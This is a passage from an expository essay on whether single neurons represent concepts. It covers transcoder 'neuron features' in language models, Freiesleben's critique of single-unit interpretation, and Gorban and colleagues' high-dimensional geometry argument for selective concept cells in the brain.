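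Neurons in one mixture-of-experts model, a design with many more neurons than an ordinary model of its kind, matched 20.1 percent of the phrases. Having more units seems to allow more specific ones, which supports the idea that much of the sharing happens because there are too few units. It also fits one definition of a feature that Elhage and colleagues consider, which is a property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to.

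Many transcoder features were copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of most models they tested, neuron features made up around half or more of all feature activations. They were also the most reproducible features. When the researchers trained a transcoder with a million features twice from different random starts, only about 22,000 features reappeared, which is close to the original layer's 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately.

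The researchers also compared how transcoders and the real MLP block respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored the same, while all its other features together scored about 0.05. Removing the contributions of the relevant neuron features reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 percent.

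Some features seem to improve on neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons in one layer that also responded to unrelated things. Transcoder features combined two to four neurons and gave a cleaner signal for the colour. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses such features or whether the transcoder only makes them easy to see. They also measured interpretability automatically and did not systematically study human judgments.

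These results support interpreting single neurons mainly in later layers, because neuron features were almost absent from the early layers of Gemma 3 4B. Yona and colleagues found nearly all of their candidate entity cells in the first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B, so the agreement between neurons and learned features may not extend to those cells.

Counting each neuron twice, once for positive activations and once for negative ones, has no close counterpart in the brain. A spiking cell can't fire fewer than zero times, and many concept cells are almost silent at baseline, so a drop in firing has little room to carry a second meaning. In this respect, a concept cell is simpler to interpret than a neuron in a modern language model.

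Learning features from patients' recordings is harder than learning them from a network. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend at least four times as many features as neurons. For N recorded neurons, that means 4N features with N output weights each, or 4N² weights. Showing T stimuli produces NT measurements, so measurements outnumber weights only if T is greater than 4N. A session with 42 units would need more than 168 pictures, about twice the usual number. The 2,286 neurons recorded during the film would require more than 9,144 distinct moments, but the film lasts only 4,980 seconds. Assuming that few features are active at once makes the problem easier, but the learned features would need to be checked on new recordings, just as Shabalin and Piotrowski checked features across training runs.

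### Freiesleben's case against single units

Freiesleben accepts that networks work well and learn some human concepts, but disputes that they represent these concepts in single units. To represent a concept, a unit would have to meet both conditions described earlier, the first about its activity and the second about its role in predictions.

In the evidence Freiesleben reviewed, units met the first condition poorly. Even in the best published examples from Network Dissection, the overlap between the area where a unit responded and the area of the object was at most 30 percent of their combined area. In ResNet, only about a quarter of the labelled concepts matched any unit, and most of those matched several. "Airplane" matched up to 37 units. Images generated to activate a unit were no more reliable. Three such images for one unit showed cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies, so a researcher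 who had seen only the first image might have called the unit a cat detector.

On the second condition, Freiesleben cites the ablation study by Zhou and colleagues, in which removing a unit reduced performance on a class by about 8 percent on average and by 50 percent in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm.

That inference is weak. If each removal eliminated 8 percent of the network's remaining correct answers for airplanes, removing 37 units would leave about 5 percent of the original correct answers (0.92³⁷). The loss could be smaller if many of the units matter little, or larger if they back one another up. Researchers have to remove the units together to measure the combined loss.

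Newer work on language models is a better reply. Arora and colleagues studied 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. In most of the examples, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state by setting the neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value. They didn't need to reverse the activation's sign, so one of the doubts about the Obama neuron doesn't apply here.

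This neuron nearly meets both of Freiesleben's conditions, but for a step in a task ("name the capital") more than for a thing in the world. The researchers chose it because it had the largest estimated effect in its group, so we can infer little from it about how common such neurons are. Freiesleben focused on networks trained to classify and expected generative models to be more promising, and language models are generative. The entity cells that passed Yona and colleagues' suppression tests are another partial answer, with the limits described earlier.

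Freiesleben's argument does not apply directly to the brain, which the paper deliberately leaves aside. Within the stimuli tested, the best concept cells easily meet Freiesleben's condition on activity. Researchers cannot yet show that these cells meet the other condition, because that would require silencing one and testing the patient.

### What one cell with many inputs can do

Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2018) argue in *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* that we should expect highly selective single cells. They base this on the same geometry that makes superposition possible. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If each stimulus reaches a cell as a random pattern over many inputs, a cell whose connections match one pattern will receive a large total from that pattern and a small one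 from nearly all others. A threshold between the two totals makes the cell selective.

Gorban and colleagues prove a guarantee for stimuli spread evenly through a ball. A cell tuned to a new random stimulus will reject M others with a probability of at least 1 − ψ if

M < ψ(2α)ⁿ

where n is the number of inputs and α, between 0.5 and 1, sets the threshold as a fraction of the response to the preferred stimulus. The table uses α = 0.9 and a 99 percent chance of success.

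| Inputs | Other stimuli the cell can reject |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3 |
| 30 | 455,000 |
| 50 | 58 billion |

Calvo Tapia and colleagues simulated how a cell could acquire this selectivity. Their model neurons start with random connections and strengthen those that match whatever makes them fire. In one simulation with 30 inputs, neurons typically responded to 25 of 400 stimuli before learning and to one afterwards. The ability to become this selective appeared fairly abruptly once neurons had about 10 to 20 inputs. A second layer then learned to respond to several patterns that arrived close together in time, as a concept cell might link a face with a name. If a cell had to link too many patterns, it began to respond to wrong ones. The researchers compare this to the Aniston cell's response to Kudrow.

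The mathematics also helps reconcile the monkey recordings with selective cells elsewhere. Chang and Tsao described faces in 50 dimensions, using cells that each responded to many faces. If faces were spread evenly through that space, a single later cell receiving input from those cells could pick out one face from billions.

The most obvious objection is that real faces are not spread evenly. *Symphony of high-dimensional brain* (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2019) answers commentators including Věra Kůrková, who pointed out that real data are neither independent nor uniform. Gorban and colleagues' later theorems drop both assumptions, but still require that no very small region of the space contains a large share of the stimuli. If one does, other parts of the system must process the data first, and the researchers doubt that simple cells working separately could do this. The selective cell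 then depends on a network of less selective ones, as Plaut and McClelland argued about knowledge.

The method has had some success with real data. Gorban and colleagues added one artificial neuron to a network that detected pedestrians in a video and had produced 189 false alarms. The neuron could remove individual false alarms without losing any correct detections. As they trained it to remove more, it also began to reject real pedestrians.

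Other commentators questioned whether the theory describes the brain. Gabriel Kreiman noted that models with few dimensions explain much of what neurons do. Gorban and colleagues replied that the same geometry can explain why such simple descriptions work, and they accepted that the brain may turn out to be low-dimensional. If it is, a cell with thousands of connections might have only a few independent inputs, and the guarantee in the table would shrink. Cees van Leeuwen objected that the model leaves out important properties of brains, such as interactions through electric fields. Gorban and colleagues answered that every model leaves something out and that simple ones can still be useful.

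Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that a cell can be selective, not that evolution or learning has made it so. Gorban and colleagues also show that one cell can respond to several unrelated patterns and still reject a huge number of others, provided it has several times as many inputs as patterns it responds to. Those patterns could all belong to one concept, such as Aniston's face, written name and voice, but they could equally be Aniston, a bridge and a piece of toast.
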